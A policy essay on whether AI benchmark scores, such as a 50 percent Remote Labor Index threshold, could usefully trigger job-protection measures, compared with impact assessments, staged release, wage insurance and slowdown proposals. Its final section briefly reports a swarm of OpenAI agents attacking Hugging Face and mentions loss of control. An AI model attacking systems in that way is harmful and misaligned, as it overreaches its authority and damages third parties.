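Anthropic gives policymakers two very different impressions. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei expected half of all entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone within one to five years. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory saw no significant impact of AI on American jobs. Both statements can be true, because one is a forecast and the other describes the present, but they would give little help to an official deciding where to set the threshold.

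Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, offers a possible reply. He compares developers' early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, finds faults in and improves. Waiting for mature research, he argues, could take decades. Critics should therefore focus less on how rough a framework is and more on how often the company revises it.

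This works well if mistakes do little harm. If a developer publishes an economic assessment that turns out to be unnecessary, it wastes some staff time. If it withholds a useful model for a year, all its customers lose the benefits, and the company has a strong reason to abandon the rule after the first false alarm. The objection is therefore convincing against withholding models but fairly weak against reporting.

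### What would a 50 percent threshold do?

Suppose a law banned developers from releasing a model if an AI agent using it completed at least 50 percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. If the best score kept growing at the same rate as between the index's launch and July 2026, it would pass 50 percent around the start of 2027. That rate is calculated from two results and partly reflects a better setup, but legislators couldn't assume they had years to prepare.

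At a 50 percent success rate and $150 per attempt, an acceptable project would cost $300 before anyone checked it, less than half the average freelancer's fee. Clients would already have had a financial reason to switch to AI at a success rate of about 24 percent, so the law would take effect only after replacing freelancers had become profitable.

The warning might come even later for office workers. Most of the employment gap among young workers had opened before the index was published, and any contribution AI made to that gap came from models far below the threshold. The index consists mostly of visual work, so it could give animators some warning but clerks almost none.

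It is also unclear whom the law would bind. The score is for an agent, which combines a model with software, a budget and a time limit. If another company's software raises a model's score from 40 to 50 percent, the model's developer may have been unable to predict this before release. But if the law requires testing the model without such software, the developer can release it at 40 percent and let customers add the software. Earlier models would also stay on sale, and one that scored 49 percent could spread through the whole economy.

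A developer could stay below the threshold by testing its model with a small budget or few tools, unless the law fixed both. It could also focus on improving the model at accounting while leaving it weak at 3D design, which would keep the overall score low but would not protect accountants from disruption.

Bad grading could also make a model cross the legal threshold almost at once. If an AI judge overrated models as much as the Center for AI Safety's did in July, a score of 50 percent would correspond to only 17 to 22 percent from human evaluators, just above July's best result of 15.8 percent.

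Even with perfect graders, there would be some uncertainty because the index has only 240 projects. If we treat them as a random sample of freelance work, the margin of error at 50 percent is about plus or minus 6 percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would have roughly a 7 percent chance of crossing the threshold by luck, while one with a true rate of 55 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of staying below it. A developer could raise the chance of staying below the threshold by testing several versions and submitting the worst.

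### Other kinds of threshold

A threshold doesn't have to stop a release. The main alternatives differ in what sets them off and in who has to act.

| Design | What sets it off | What follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on release | A benchmark score | The developer withholds the model | A false alarm is very expensive, and rivals may sell a similar model |
| Economic impact assessment | A new model, or a fairly low score | The developer publishes the expected effects on work | The developer can publish something vague |
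| Advance notice | A fairly low score | The government learns of the model before release | The government may do nothing |
| Staged release | A high score | Some customers get access before others | Those who wait can go to a rival |
| Public support | Employment or wage data | Workers receive money or training | Some harm comes first |

#### Impact assessments and advance notice

A useful assessment would report how well the model performed on each occupation's tasks, what it cost compared with a worker's pay, and how early customers used it. According to Brookings, some US state bills would similarly require employers to assess the impact of automation before new technology changes the core of a job. It would make sense to ask both developers and employers for assessments, because developers know much earlier what a model can do and employers know whether they intend to cut staff.

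The risk is that companies would treat the assessment as a formality. thezvi says he doesn't know how to specify a safety report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. A report on jobs might be even easier to game, because outsiders can repeat a test but can't check a forecast until it is too late. Some developers might also publish impressive results as advertising.

Advance notice would give a labour ministry perhaps 90 days before the release. That is too short to rebuild an unemployment insurance system, but long enough to collect figures on hiring in the affected occupations, which officials could compare with hiring after the release. The notice would probably have to be confidential, because traders could profit from knowing that a model was about to transform an industry. But confidential notice wouldn't help workers prepare.

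Unions mostly want notice from employers. Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union said in a Brookings Institution discussion that workers need commitments on notice and consultation when AI disrupts their jobs (Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes, 2025). She also wants incentives for companies to keep their staff, such as taxes or shorter working weeks. Notice from an employer comes later than notice from a developer, but people can learn from it that their own jobs are at risk.

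#### Staged release

In September 2026 Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He was talking about safety, but a developer could also release a model in stages to limit job losses. The government would check employment data after each stage before allowing more customers to use the model.

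Staged release could even help improve the weak forecasts. Suppose 1,000 firms want a new model and a lottery gives 500 of them access six months early. Researchers could compare hiring in the two groups and estimate how many jobs the model adds or removes. The estimate might be too optimistic, because the early firms could hire more people by taking business from the others. Six months may also be too short for firms to reorganise. Still, this would be better evidence than comparing firms that chose to adopt AI with firms that didn't.

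Anthropic has cautiously supported slowing the spread of AI to protect workers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied Amodei's essay, says that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, policymakers will need to consider the pace of its rollout. It suggests, among other measures, giving firms incentives to manage displacement gradually. *Brief #14* from Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on AI and the economy, describes this as conditional support for slowing down if displacement outpaces the economy's ability to adjust. Because the condition is displacement itself, even a very high benchmark score wouldn't meet it.

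#### Support that starts automatically

Wage insurance partly compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If a clerk who earned $50,000 finds work at $38,000, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay her $6,000 a year. Amodei recommends it, along with tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. He expects many people to need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Governments could finance that support by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

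Anthropic's proposals vary with the level of unemployment. At 10 percent, it would prioritize more generous unemployment insurance, with extra help for the worst-hit sectors and relief for basic needs. OpenAI also wants extra support to start automatically when displacement passes a set level.

A trigger that works in a sudden recession could miss a slow rise in unemployment. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states with high unemployment. Under the standard rule, the share of insured workers claiming benefits has to average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. If the rate went from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 5 percent over three years, the last figure would be only 114 percent of the earlier average, and the extra benefits wouldn't start.

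Any trigger that counts benefit claims also misses graduates who never found a first job. A better trigger would use employment by age and occupation, but those data would have to arrive quickly. The Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* recommends that the federal government modernise its statistics and collect more of them in real time.

Wage insurance and similar support have two advantages over restricting models. Officials don't have to prove that AI caused a particular layoff, since people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need money too. A false alarm also does limited damage, because wage insurance pays only people whose pay has fallen. But the help arrives after the harm has started. A sensible compromise would be for governments to respond to high benchmark scores with cheap preparations, such as collecting better data and speeding up benefit systems, and to wait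 for employment data before paying out large sums.

### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings sorts the many proposals of 2025 and 2026 into four types.

| Type | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs without discouraging AI in general | Bans on using AI in place of certain professionals; impact assessments by employers |
| Steers | Encourage employers and workers to make less risky choices | Taxes on companies that replace workers; training for nursing and skilled trades |
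| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | Wage insurance; a right to retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who shares in the wealth | A shorter working week; public wealth funds |

These policies mostly apply to employers and governments, and none of the examples depends on a model's test results. In 2025, Illinois passed laws that prohibit using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills in other states would protect media workers, schoolteachers and commercial truck drivers. Such bans are easy to apply because they name the occupation and don't require a forecast. But they protect only the professions legislators choose. Brookings also notes that some of the laws are clearly meant to protect consumers as well as jobs.

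Several proposed policies would make replacing workers more expensive. Lawmakers in New York have introduced bills to tax companies that replace workers or to deny them subsidies. Bill Gates suggested a "robot tax" nearly ten years ago to slow automation and pay for retraining. Anthropic has listed taxes on automation as something governments might consider if AI causes measurable job losses, though it says it doesn't necessarily endorse the ideas on its list. Such a tax would have the same problem as the usage data, because officials would have to decide whether AI had replaced a worker or helped one.

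Other bills would require employers to disclose layoffs related to AI. The best known in Congress is the bipartisan AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. Large employers would report such layoffs to the Department of Labor, along with positions they had left unfilled because of AI. The data on unfilled positions may be more valuable, since employers seem to have cut back mainly on hiring. But employers would decide whether AI was the reason, and could have a motive to exaggerate or deny AI's role. These reports would be most useful if researchers could compare them with payroll records.

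Union contracts can also slow the adoption of AI. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on its use after a long strike in 2023, but few of the workers most exposed to AI could do the same. Just under 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings reports that the more exposed a job is, the less likely the worker is to be unionised. For most office workers, protection would therefore have to come from legislation.

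### Do the calls to slow down mention jobs?

In September, Amodei named "serious economic disruption" as one of AI's main risks, alongside loss of control, cyberattack and bioterrorism. But his two reasons for slowing down are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, neither of which concerns jobs. He proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He adds that a slowdown would give society more time to debate publicly how to use AI, and that debate could include its effects on work.

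Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He doesn't refer to jobs in the quoted statement.

Amodei made more detailed proposals on November 30, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a powerful new model to build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before proceeding. None of the proposals listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* is about employment. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, but Casar's stated reason is that people couldn't control it.

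Slower development would give workers and governments some extra time, even if that isn't its purpose. But it wouldn't stop employers from adopting the models already on sale.
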